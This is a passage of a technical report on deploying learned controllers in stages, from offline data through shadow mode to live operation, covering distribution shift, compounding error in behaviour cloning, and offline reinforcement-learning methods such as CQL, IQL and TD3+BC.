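# Staged deployment of learned controllers, from offline data to online operation under distribution shift

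## Why are learned controllers put into operation in stages?

A learned controller is a program that runs a physical system, such as a robot, a vehicle, an aircraft or a building's cooling plant, using a rule that a computer derived from data. Ordinary controllers follow rules that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. Developers seldom give a learned controller full control at once. They train it on records of past operation, test it where it can do no damage, let it control a small part of the real system under supervision, and give it more control if the results remain good. They work in stages because each step changes the situations the controller meets, so good results at one step do not guarantee good results at the next.

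### A cooling plant and the basic terms

In some large buildings, chillers cool water, pumps circulate it to absorb heat from the rooms, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. A rule-based controller may have run such a plant for years, logging its readings and commands. Its rules, called the Sequence of Operations, determine when each machine switches on and which setpoints it receives. A setpoint is a target, such as chilled water at 42 °F (about 5.6 °C), that the machine's own control loop works to hold. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two real plants of this kind, where DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested a learned controller.

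Every five minutes, the sensors in those plants record temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running. These readings are the **state**, which Luo and colleagues reduced to 50 numbers. The **action** is the set of commands sent back to the plant, in their case 12 setpoints and on/off switches. The **reward** is a number that scores each step. To save energy, they set it to minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. They handled comfort and equipment safety through separate constraints, 59 on the actions and 24 on the readings that follow.

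A **policy** is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. **Offline data** is a fixed set of records that the learner cannot add to. The **behaviour policy** is the existing controller or human operator whose actions produced those records; here it is the Sequence of Operations. Engineers call the records **demonstrations** when they come from a skilled operator or a trusted controller and the learner's task is to copy the recorded behaviour.

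Once a policy has control, it operates in a **closed loop**: its actions affect what it observes next. If it lowers the target for the water coming back from the cooling towers, the next readings show colder water, harder-working fans and a chiller with less to do. An action can therefore cost energy now and save more later, and the reward for a single step is a poor guide. The usual remedy is a **value function**, also called the critic, which is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state, or from an action in that state. In the standard notation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the quantity to estimate is

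Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

for a plant that starts in state s, receives action a, and follows the policy from then on. E stands for the average over the ways events might turn out, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, chose γ = 0.98 for the cooling valves of a hotel. With five-minute steps that gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 50 steps, or a little over four hours. Luo and colleagues dropped the discount and predicted average power over a fixed window, partly because facility managers find a window easier to understand. Their controller then drew up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step, discarded those that it predicted would break a constraint, and usually chose the one with the best score. Most of those candidates were actions that nobody had ever tried in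 that building.

### Two meanings of "online"

Plant engineers call a controller online when it is connected and running. In machine learning, "online" usually means that the policy learns from data it collects by acting. A controller can be online in one sense but not the other, so this report uses two terms. **Online operation** is control of the real system, whether or not the policy is still changing. **Online learning** is updating the policy from data it gathers while controlling the real system.

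A frozen policy is the simpler case. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a racing agent for the video game Gran Turismo, which its developers trained in simulation and then raced against champion players as a fixed controller. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, by contrast, retrained its value function every day on all the data collected so far, including data from its own time in control. Ali and colleagues list that system as "frozen", with "periodic" online updates. Both labels are defensible, since the policy stayed fixed within a day and changed between days. For a safety case the daily change matters more, because a test of one day's policy does not cover the retrained policies that follow.

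The hotel system that Ali and colleagues built shows that a controller can also learn without being in control. Its first version is frozen, and its second learns every night, on a small computer in the building, from the day's records. The existing building controller still issues every command, so neither version has operated a valve. The nightly updates use data from the existing controller's decisions, so this is neither online operation nor online learning.

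### The usual sequence

The plant already has a working controller, possibly a good one, so a learned policy may add little. In one simulated chiller plant in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), a learned policy beat a well-tuned rule by only 1.3%. Luo and colleagues measured larger savings on two real plants, about 9% and 13%, but these are still modest compared with the cost of a damaged chiller or a building without cooling, and one of the sites housed a clinic. The design of those trials gave some protection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the learner adjusted the targets of a trusted controller instead of driving the equipment directly. The remaining protection has to come from giving the policy control in stages.

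The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a typical path of six stages. A policy must pass a check, called a **gate**, before it moves to the next stage.

**Offline evaluation** uses days of the log that the developers withheld from training. It exposes programming errors, forbidden commands and poor predictions. It can also include **off-policy evaluation**, which uses data collected by another policy to estimate how well the new policy would do. Offline evaluation poses no risk to the plant, but it can give the developers false confidence. Luo and colleagues found that their model predicted the log well but made almost no use of the actions, because the rule-based controller had issued many of the same commands throughout. They caught the fault by changing a chiller setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what cooling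 experts expected.

**Simulator stress tests** are the first closed-loop stage, in which the policy's actions affect the next state. Developers can simulate a heat wave, a failed pump or a delayed sensor as often as they like without physical risk. However, *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which sets out what each kind of test assumes, notes that simulation provides this feedback but introduces model error. Some developers also connect real devices to the simulated plant. This provides evidence on timing and fault response, but it is also the first point at which a test could damage equipment.

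**Replay** runs the policy on recorded days, often inside a digital twin, a simulator that engineers have matched to one installation. This tests the policy against real sequences of weather and demand, with the gaps and noise of real sensors. Ali and colleagues replayed sixty days of hotel records in two and a half days, using the same code that serves live requests. The equipment is still safe at this stage, but the records reflect the old system's choices. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about scheduling software jobs, where the record omits any task that operators diverted by hand. A cooling log has a similar gap if staff took manual control on the hottest afternoons.

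**Shadow mode** runs the new policy on live inputs and logs its choices while another controller acts. It reveals current faults and faults in the live connection. In the hotel, Ali and colleagues discovered that the fans of the room units were off in 23% of the live readings, although the historical export had shown them as always on, and that an energy meter needed repair. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on software upgrades for robots and similar agents in which unstable retry behaviour appeared reliably in shadow mode, under live timing, but never in isolated tests. The danger to the plant is small as long as the policy cannot write commands, which Ali and colleagues ensured with two independent locks. Shadow mode cannot show how the plant would have responded to the commands it never received.

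**Limited live use**, which software engineers call a canary deployment, is the first stage at which the policy's commands reach the machines. Developers can now measure comfort and energy use under the policy's control, but the policy could make both worse. They limit this risk by restricting the hours, the equipment or the range of commands, and by keeping a simpler, trusted **backup controller** that takes over when the learned policy looks unsafe. Luo and colleagues alternated days between the learned controller and the rule-based one for three months at each site. They discarded the data from the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's score.

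**Full use** extends control to the whole **operating domain**, meaning the weather, loads and other conditions in which the system has approval to run. Rare events and slow changes appear only at this stage, with the entire plant exposed. Bista therefore makes tested monitoring and rollback a condition of entry. Rollback restores an earlier version of the policy or the old controller, but it has a built-in delay. In robot experiments with deliberately degraded software modules, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested a rollback rule that acted once performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The rule could respond only after a bad module was already in use, and its misses clustered in one run in which it detected nothing. A gate can stop a bad module before it is used, so rollback is a second line of defence. Rollback is also incomplete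 in a cooling plant, because restoring a file takes moments but doesn't reset the temperature of the water in the pipes.

### Four sources of distribution shift

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the situations in the training or test data and those in which the policy operates. It arises in four ways at the cooling plant.

A learned policy's own actions cause distribution shift, because the policy must depart from the logged actions to improve on them. Levine and colleagues describe learning from fixed data as answering "what if" questions about actions that the behaviour policy did not take, and they identify the resulting shift as the fundamental challenge. In the trials of Luo and colleagues, the learned controller sometimes cooled the water from the towers further than the rule-based controller did, using more energy at the towers to save a larger amount at the chillers.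 The plant then passed through states that were scarce in the rule-based controller's log. A small error in such a state also affects the next state, so errors can compound.

A policy can earn an excellent score in an inaccurate simulator by exploiting relationships that the real building does not have. Ali and colleagues had no physical model of the hotel, so the first version of their controller learned in a simulator that found the seven most similar moments in the log and based its predictions on what had followed them. In the log, valves are open when rooms are hot, because the old controller opens them in response to heat. For some units, the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the cooling that opening a valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use also moved in opposite directions in the simulator, although they rose and fell together in the raw data.

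The system a policy controls can change for reasons unrelated to the policy's actions. Scale and dirt build up in a chiller over months and years and reduce its efficiency, and cleaning the chiller suddenly raises it again. Luo and colleagues also saw temperature readings jump after technicians recalibrated the sensors, and engineers changed the software between the policy and the equipment several times during the trials. In one of the hotels that Ali and colleagues studied, energy use relative to the peak heat content of the outdoor air was 26% higher in December 2025 than a year earlier.

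A policy that keeps retraining can become one that its original tests did not cover. Suppose the plant's policy passes its tests in spring and then retrains every night through a mild summer. By August, the policy in control behaves differently from the one that was tested. When Ali and colleagues ran their learning procedure as first specified on recorded days, without moving any real valves, the policy drifted 49 to 90 percentage points of valve opening away from the existing controller. They then added a term that keeps each new version close to the policy already in place.

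These sources of distribution shift need different remedies. When the policy's actions take a healthy plant into unfamiliar states, the old records are still accurate, and the developers need to add data from the new states. When a chiller has fouled, the same command produces a different result, so the old records are out of date and training on more of them would make the policy worse.

### What each gate leaves untested

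The main difficulty of staged deployment is that a policy passes the test at each stage using data collected under conditions that the next stage changes.

| Gate passed after | Conditions behind the evidence | What the next step changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Past days under the rule-based controller | The policy's actions now alter the readings |
| Simulator stress tests | A model of the plant and invented emergencies | Real sequences of weather, demand and sensor noise |
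| Replay | Recorded days | Today's equipment, meters and software |
| Shadow mode | The live plant, still under the old controller | The policy's commands reach the machines |
| Limited live use | Certain hours, equipment or seasons, under close watch | The whole plant in all approved conditions |
| Entry to full use | The policy and plant as tested | The plant ages, and updates may replace the policy |

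Ali and colleagues arrange their evidence in stages because passing a test supports a narrower claim than it appears to. A comparison in the simulator supports conclusions about the simulator, and shadow mode supports conclusions about the controller's advice. Only an active pilot supports conclusions about comfort and energy. After sixty days of replay, they claim that the controller is fit to take control, but not that it would outperform the one it is to replace.

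The step from shadow mode to live use is the hardest to prepare for, because developers cannot observe how the real plant behaves under the new policy until the policy controls it. They can only gather this evidence a little at a time, for example by running the policy on alternate days or on a few machines, with the old controller ready to take over.

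## Why does a policy that copies its data well drift off course when it takes control?

The simplest way to train a policy from demonstrations is **behaviour cloning**. Developers fit a model to predict the action that the demonstrator chose in each recorded situation. The research literature calls the demonstrator the **expert**, whether that is a person or an existing controller. The method needs no reward and no experiments on the real system. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as the dominant way to learn from a fixed set of demonstrations.

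Behaviour cloning treats control as a series of separate predictions, as in image classification, but a policy's actions affect what it sees next. If a driving policy steers slightly too far left, it has to choose its next action from that position. If the expert's records contain few views from there, that action is likely to be worse, and the car moves further from anything the expert recorded.

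This problem appeared in one of the first learned drivers, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau described in 1988. ALVINN learned to steer a van from human driving. Because a competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, the records contained almost no examples of how to return from the edge, and a better driver would have provided even fewer.

### What a 1% error rate costs

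Suppose a policy chooses a different action from the expert in 1% of the situations in the expert's records, and a task lasts 100 steps. If each error affects only the step on which it occurs, the policy is off course for 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average.

Now suppose that the policy never recovers from an error. The chance that it has made no error by step t is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of steps off course is

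(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37.

Both policies get the same score on an offline test, because the test includes only situations the expert encountered. They differ in what happens after an error, which the test doesn't cover.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. Without recovery, the policy is off course for about 0.5 steps in a 10-step task and about 2 steps in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound of this form in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

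J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the learned policy, π* is the expert, T is the number of steps (the **horizon**), and ε is the policy's error rate in situations the expert encounters. Each step costs between 0 and 1. In the example, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, the whole run, so it guarantees nothing. Its general form is still right, because in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon. Researchers call this growth **compounding error**.

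### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called **DAgger**, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the records.
2. The policy controls the system for several runs, and the developers record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
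3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action that the expert would have taken.
4. The developers add the newly labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this method as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor policy would collect data in situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found, however, that giving the policy full control after the first round often worked best.

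DAgger improves the bound because it measures the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. To see why that helps, imagine a run under the expert's control, then one in which the policy takes the first step and the expert the rest, then one in which the policy takes the first two steps, and so on. Each change gives the policy one more action, after which the expert takes over. If the expert can repair any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most u, and ε is now the error rate in the policy's own situations, the T changes together give

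J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

If a wrong action takes at most three steps to repair, a policy with a 1% error rate loses at most 3 steps in 100, so the bound now grows linearly with the horizon T. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

The training still has to find a policy with a low error rate in the situations it encounters when in control. Each round trains on everything collected so far, so the average error on newly visited situations approaches the best that any one policy could achieve across all of them. At least one policy in the series must then do about that well in the situations it encounters. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. The final error rate may also be higher than in behaviour cloning, since the policy has to copy the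 expert over a wider range of situations.

DAgger is awkward to use in staged deployment because it gives a policy control before anyone has reason to trust it. That is acceptable in the video games that Ross and colleagues used, but not in a chiller plant. DAgger also needs the expert's time in every round. Developers can instead run the policy in a simulator, which introduces its own errors, or let a person correct it during live training, which a later section covers.

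### Why a longer task need not be harder

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how low the error gets with a certain number of demonstrations, and reached a more favourable conclusion.

They studied behaviour cloning with the **logarithmic loss**, or log-loss. For each recorded action, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the policy assigned to that action. Adding these losses over a run gives a score for the expert's whole sequence of actions. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is then at most of the order of

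R × log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward in a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrated runs. The horizon does not appear. If a robot earns one point for completing a delivery, a longer route does not weaken the guarantee. If it can earn one point at every step, R equals T and the cost grows linearly, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are repairable.

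Suppose there are a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and 1,000 demonstrated runs. A candidate that departs from the expert in at least 2% of runs has at most a 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, about two in a billion, of matching all 1,000. The chance that any of the million candidates is this poor and still matches every run is therefore below 0.2%. The calculation counts whole runs, so the result is the same whether each run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

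The policy in the earlier example, with its 1% error rate per step, would depart from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs. It would almost certainly fail to match at least one of the first dozen demonstrations. Longer demonstrations make small error rates easier to detect, so the error rate ε falls as T grows, which offsets one factor of T in the quadratic bound.

The result holds only if the candidates include the expert's policy and the same rule applies at every step. If the policy uses a separate rule for each step, the demonstrations provide less evidence about each rule and the quadratic growth can return. It can also return if the expert acts partly at random and earns rewards throughout the run. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the candidates, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on log-loss behaviour cloning in general. They still expect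 interaction to help in practice, but consider existing theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain when.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. They varied the length of a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and performance relative to the expert stayed level or improved as the tasks got longer.

### Why small errors can still grow exponentially

The elimination argument requires candidates that match the expert's actions exactly. This is realistic when the action is turning a switch on or off, but not when it is setting a valve that can stand at any position between open and closed.

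*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that an algorithm can learn a continuous curve from n exact samples with an error of about 1/n but have no chance of predicting the curve's exact value at a new point. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not cover this case because it relies on a measure equivalent to exact matching, under which even an excellent estimate always counts as wrong. Rounding every action to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could themselves compound.

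One might expect small errors to be harmless in a system that damps them. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore examined systems with **exponential stability**, in which the effect of a disturbance dies away by at least a fixed proportion per step, up to a constant factor. They required this both without any control and under the expert's control. Even then, they constructed tasks in which a policy's error in operation is at least a constant times

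1.05ᵀ × (the error achievable on the expert's data),

up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The result applies to policies that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. These policies respond smoothly to the current state, ignore earlier states, and add the same kind of random noise, if any, in every state. The result holds for any training method that uses only the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, which must also avoid misjudging the value of untested actions.

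### Two plants with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two plants and two experts. Each plant is stable both without control and under its own expert, but each expert would destabilise the other plant. The demonstrations look the same in both, so the learning algorithm cannot determine which plant they came from.

The state of each plant includes two quantities, x and y. In the relevant demonstrations only y varies, so they show how the expert responds to y but not to x. A policy that copies the response to y must still have some response to x, whose strength is a number a. For one choice of the constants in the construction, each step multiplies a small deviation in x by

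- 1.2 + a in one plant
- −0.95 + a in the other.

A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That interval is 2 wide, but the two multipliers are always 2.15 apart, so no value of a makes deviations shrink in both plants. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes deviations grow by 7.5% per step in either plant. After 100 steps, a deviation is about 1,400 times its original size.

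The plant would have remained stable without control. In one of the plants, that stability depends on the effect of y on x, which the expert's response to y cancels. The expert compensates by also responding to x. A policy that copies only the response to y, which is the one visible in the data, removes the plant's natural stability without replacing it. The full proof adds a region of states where the expert's rule is too complicated to learn exactly, and small errors there cause the first deviation in x.

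The argument depends on the algorithm not having the plant's equations. With them, it could search only among policies that keep the plant stable, although finding one might take a lot of computation. Plant engineers often have an approximate model, which may rule out some of the dangerous cases.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a plant of this kind. As training continued, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the plant rose. A deployment gate based on held-out error would therefore have promoted the later, worse policy. Random commands did better than every learned policy in the test because the plant damped their effects.

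These results concern the worst plants in a class, and most real plants may be easier. Foster and colleagues found no harm from a longer horizon in a walking task that also had continuous actions.

### Which policies and data escape the result

A policy can avoid the bound by violating one of the conditions for being simple. Suppose that a deviation x becomes either 2x or −2x at the next step, depending on the plant, before the policy adds its command. A policy that alternates between commands of −2x and +2x, where x is the current deviation, will bring the deviation to zero within two steps. If the first command has the wrong sign, it makes the deviation larger, but the second removes it.

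A policy that uses **action chunks** also doesn't base each action on the latest state. It observes the state once, produces a sequence of several actions and carries them out before it observes again.

A policy can also vary its randomness with the state. In the same example, it could toss a coin at each step to choose between the two corrections, and it would soon pick the right one. **Diffusion policies**, which start from random noise and refine it into an action, can represent choices like this. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. However, a random policy can make a run of wrong choices and deviate far before it makes the right one. A policy whose actions change abruptly between neighbouring states can also avoid the bound.

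In the remaining exception, the expert's states are spread smoothly enough around the usual path that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth, even in a plant that is unstable without control. The records then include the expert's responses to deviations in every direction that matters.

Spread in the expert's data is especially important for unstable systems, such as drones or walking robots, which fall or diverge without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some unstable systems with enough state variables, the error can double at every step up to a ceiling, whatever the algorithm and however complicated the policy. If the expert's data stay close to the ideal path, no method can recover the missing information from them, so developers need data from elsewhere.

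### Chunks for stable systems, noise for unstable ones

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned two of these exceptions into practical methods with guarantees. They measured **trajectory error**, the squared difference between the policy's and the expert's states and actions, capped at each step so that one very bad run could not dominate the average.

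For systems that are stable without feedback, executing actions in long enough chunks provably keeps trajectory error within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, and this multiple does not grow with the horizon. During a chunk, the policy cannot react to its own deviations and amplify them, while the system damps them. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants, so fairly short chunks can be enough. The proof assumes that the policy would stabilise some model of the system, though the model need not be accurate.

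Predicting a chunk of several actions helps only if the policy carries out the chunk. If it predicts eight actions, uses the first and then predicts again, it restores the feedback that causes the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that in a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the prediction mattered much less. The robot was suited to carrying out chunks because a low-level controller moved its hand to each requested position and kept the system stable between observations.

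Chunks made performance much worse in a simulated running robot without that protection. The policy cannot respond until a chunk ends, and an unstable system can diverge in the meantime. Long chunks also delay the response to outside disturbances.

When collecting expert data on unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the commands the system received, but recorded the commands the expert had intended. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the data include the expert's corrections. Because a policy's errors also reach the system through its commands, the noise provides the most data in the directions where errors would grow fastest.

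With half the runs noisy and half clean, trajectory error provably grows at most linearly with the horizon, as long as the expert keeps the system stable and both the system and the policies respond smoothly. The clean runs matter because using only noisy runs shifts the data away from the path the policy should follow. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones severely hurt performance in the running task.

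In simulated running and humanoid tasks, this method performed about as well as DAgger or better, although the developers collected all the data before training any policy. Collecting the data first suits staged deployment because a trusted controller stays in charge while the system visits unfamiliar states. It is still risky, since someone must deliberately disturb a real machine. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may be unsuitable for delicate robotic work. Their experts were also trained policies in simulation, which tolerate disturbances to their commands better than a human operator might.

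### How a new network changes the loop around it

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) examines what happens when developers add a neural network to a conventional controller already in use. They collect data while the controller runs the system, train the network to correct the controller's commands, and then run both together.

Lippi separates three errors in this arrangement. The **closed-loop identification error** arises before deployment. The conventional controller reacts to disturbances, so its commands correlate with them, and the network can learn the controller's reactions as if they were properties of the system. The hotel simulator of Ali and colleagues had a similar fault, reproducing the correlation between hot rooms and open valves. The **action error** arises when the network starts to act and changes the states the system visits.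 The **tracking error** arises if the network keeps learning, because its best settings change as the system moves.

The analysis of the action error gives an approximate formula for the shift in the system's state:

Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹ Λ θ̃.

Here θ̃ is the error in the network's parameters, Λ converts that error into a change in the next state, and Φ describes how much of a deviation remains one step later. I is the identity matrix, which is 1 in one dimension. In that case, if 90% of a deviation remains after each step, Φ is 0.9 and a constant error in the commands eventually has ten times its one-step effect.

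The formula assumes that the conventional controller stays in operation and keeps the system stable whatever the network's parameters are. It also assumes that the system is approximately linear near its normal path, with nearly constant responses. Under those assumptions the shift is limited, but any parameter error that affects the commands will cause some shift. Lippi also assumes that the system normally operates near its lowest-cost state, so the shift worsens performance.

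Lippi tested the idea on a simulated single joint, a simplified model of part of an exoskeleton. The network learned from 150 samples of small movements, in which the joint's nonlinear behaviour was too weak to notice, and then had to follow much larger movements. With the network frozen, the joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

That failure rate cannot be attributed to the network's actions alone, because the experiment changed the task when it introduced the network. The formula also does not cover the divergent runs, because it assumes stability. Lippi attributes the divergence to a small initial shift, which can push the joint into a region where the linear approximation no longer holds.

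The error figures cover only the 36 stable runs. The frozen network had a mean squared tracking error of 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the conventional controller alone. A network that kept learning, with a limit on the size of each update, reduced the error to 0.004. With a high learning rate and no limit, the error rose to 19. In a separate comparison, a classical adaptive controller without a neural network achieved 0.006, so most of the benefit in this example came from adapting during operation and did not require a network.

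## How is a policy trained from fixed data without trusting untested actions?

Behaviour cloning copies the behaviour policy, so it rarely improves on it. If a cooling plant's rules waste energy, a perfect copy wastes the same amount. **Offline reinforcement learning** also starts from a fixed log, but it uses the recorded rewards to look for a policy that would have earned more. Most methods learn a value function from the log and then favour the actions with the highest estimated values. The value function also gives estimates for actions that are not in the log, and these may be badly wrong.

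### One update with two cooling settings

Each record in the log holds a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. A standard method called Q-learning moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum covers every action a′ available in the next state. This step is a **Bellman update**. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action.

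Suppose a plant can supply chilled water at 42 °F or 48 °F, and the old controller always used 42 °F. At that setting the plant uses 10 kWh per step, conditions do not change, and γ is 0.98. The reward is minus the energy used, so the true value of staying at 42 °F is −10/(1 − 0.98) = −500. Suppose also that 48 °F is slightly worse, with a true value of −520, because the pumps and fans have to work harder. Nobody has tried it, so no record fixes its estimate, and the network happens to produce −400. The next target for 42 °F is then

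−10 + 0.98 × max(−500, −400) = −402.

The estimate for 42 °F was correct before the update, but the new target is 98 kWh too high. An error about a setting that nobody tried has spread to a setting with years of records. The error also spreads to earlier states. Even if only one state had the false estimate, the value of a state 50 steps before it would be about 36 kWh too high.

This can happen even if the network's estimates are not too high on average. Suppose ten untried settings each have a true value of −520, and each estimate is equally likely to be 40 too high or 40 too low. The probability that at least one is too high is 99.9%, and the maximum then selects an estimate of −480 over the correct −500. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller compared up to 100,000 candidate actions at a time, which creates many more opportunities for such errors.

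In online learning, the policy would try 48 °F, and the energy meter reading would correct the estimate. Fixed data allows no such correction, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They also note that every state in the update comes from the log, so only the actions can be untested during training. Unfamiliar states become a problem when the policy takes control. According to *Improving TD3-BC* (2022), the overestimates can compound until learning collapses completely.

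### CQL lowers the value of untested actions

**Conservative Q-learning**, or CQL, is the remedy that Kumar and colleagues proposed. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective. In its common form, training minimises

α × average[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log) ] + ½ × average[ (Q(s, a_log) − target)² ],

where a_log is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is close to the largest value when one value is clearly the largest. In the example it is about −400, so the first bracket is about 100.

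Training can shrink that bracket by lowering the estimate for 48 °F or raising the one for 42 °F. The squared term holds the estimate for 42 °F near the recorded energy use, which Levine and colleagues compare to an anchor. No term holds up the estimate for 48 °F, so it falls. Once that estimate is well below −500, the penalty is close to zero and the maximum in the Bellman update selects 42 °F again.

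If α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's choices, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. The basic proof assumes, for simplicity, that the log contains every action in each recorded state, which is not true in the cooling example.

CQL can reject a good action because the log contains few examples of it. In the version the proof covers, a policy that always chooses 48 °F loses α × (1/p − 1) of estimated value per step, where p is the share of records with that setting. The deduction is α if the old controller chose 48 °F half the time and 9α if it did so one time in ten. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL did worse on two simulated walking and running tasks as the share of random data rose. Part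 of that decline may be due to the smaller share of expert data.

### IQL learns only from recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) removed untested actions from the update altogether. Their method, **implicit Q-learning** or IQL, which they set out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, learns a separate value V(s) for each state by minimising the average of

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

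The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, and V is the average value of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.9, actions better than V count nine times as much as worse ones, so V moves towards the value of the best recorded action.

Now suppose that half the records use 42 °F, with a value of −500, and half use 44 °F, with a value of −480. V is −490 when τ is 0.5 and −482 when τ is 0.9, and neither calculation uses the false estimate for 48 °F.

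IQL then trains Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). This step averages over the different next states that can follow an action, so a setting is not permanently overvalued because a cloud happened to reduce the cooling load. Finally, IQL trains the policy by behaviour cloning, weighting each recorded action by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). If β is 0.1, 44 °F gets about 7.4 times the weight of 42 °F.

Because values pass back over many steps, IQL can combine a good morning from one day with a good afternoon from another. Kostrikov and colleagues found this especially useful in simulated mazes where no single recorded route was good. In theory, V can never exceed the value of the best action recorded in that state, so if 48 °F were the best setting, IQL could not discover it.

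A high τ also makes the method more sensitive to noise in the best-looking records. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) measured a 16.2% drop in IQL's total score when τ was too high, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* suggests 0.7 as a compromise. IQL is still a standard method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it, and *HOFLON* (2025) describes it in work on starting up industrial processes and switching them between product grades.

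### TD3+BC keeps the policy near the recorded action

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the value function's training rule alone and changed the policy's. They took TD3, an existing algorithm for continuous actions, and added a behaviour-cloning term. The policy π maximises the average of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action and λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q.

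Suppose the permitted range of 40 to 50 °F is rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Then 42 °F becomes −0.6 and 48 °F becomes 0.6, so the penalty for moving from one to the other is 1.2² = 1.44. If the average size of Q is 500, λ is 0.005 and the false saving of 100 kWh adds only 0.5, so between these two settings the policy keeps 42 °F. A false saving of 300 kWh would add 1.5, which is more than the penalty, and the policy would choose 48 °F. The method therefore limits the damage from overestimates but does not rule it out.

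On 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, TD3+BC scored a total of 979, compared with 595 for behaviour cloning and 764 for CQL. It trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took over four hours. The comparison may be unfair to CQL, whose public code scored below its published results.

The behaviour-cloning term in TD3+BC pulls the policy towards bad recorded actions as strongly as towards good ones. With random data from a running robot, TD3+BC scored 10 and CQL scored 22. The constant that balances reward against imitation also matters. Changing it from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but some scores fell at 1 and at 4.

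Fujimoto and Gu also found that, with every offline method they tested, the same trained policy could do well in one run and badly in the next. Policies trained online with TD3 were much steadier. A policy that sometimes fails badly could therefore pass a gate based on average performance.

### What the log has to cover

These methods limit the damage from missing data but cannot replace it. Researchers measure how much is missing with the **concentrability coefficient**, which *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines as

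C(π) = max over s, a of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

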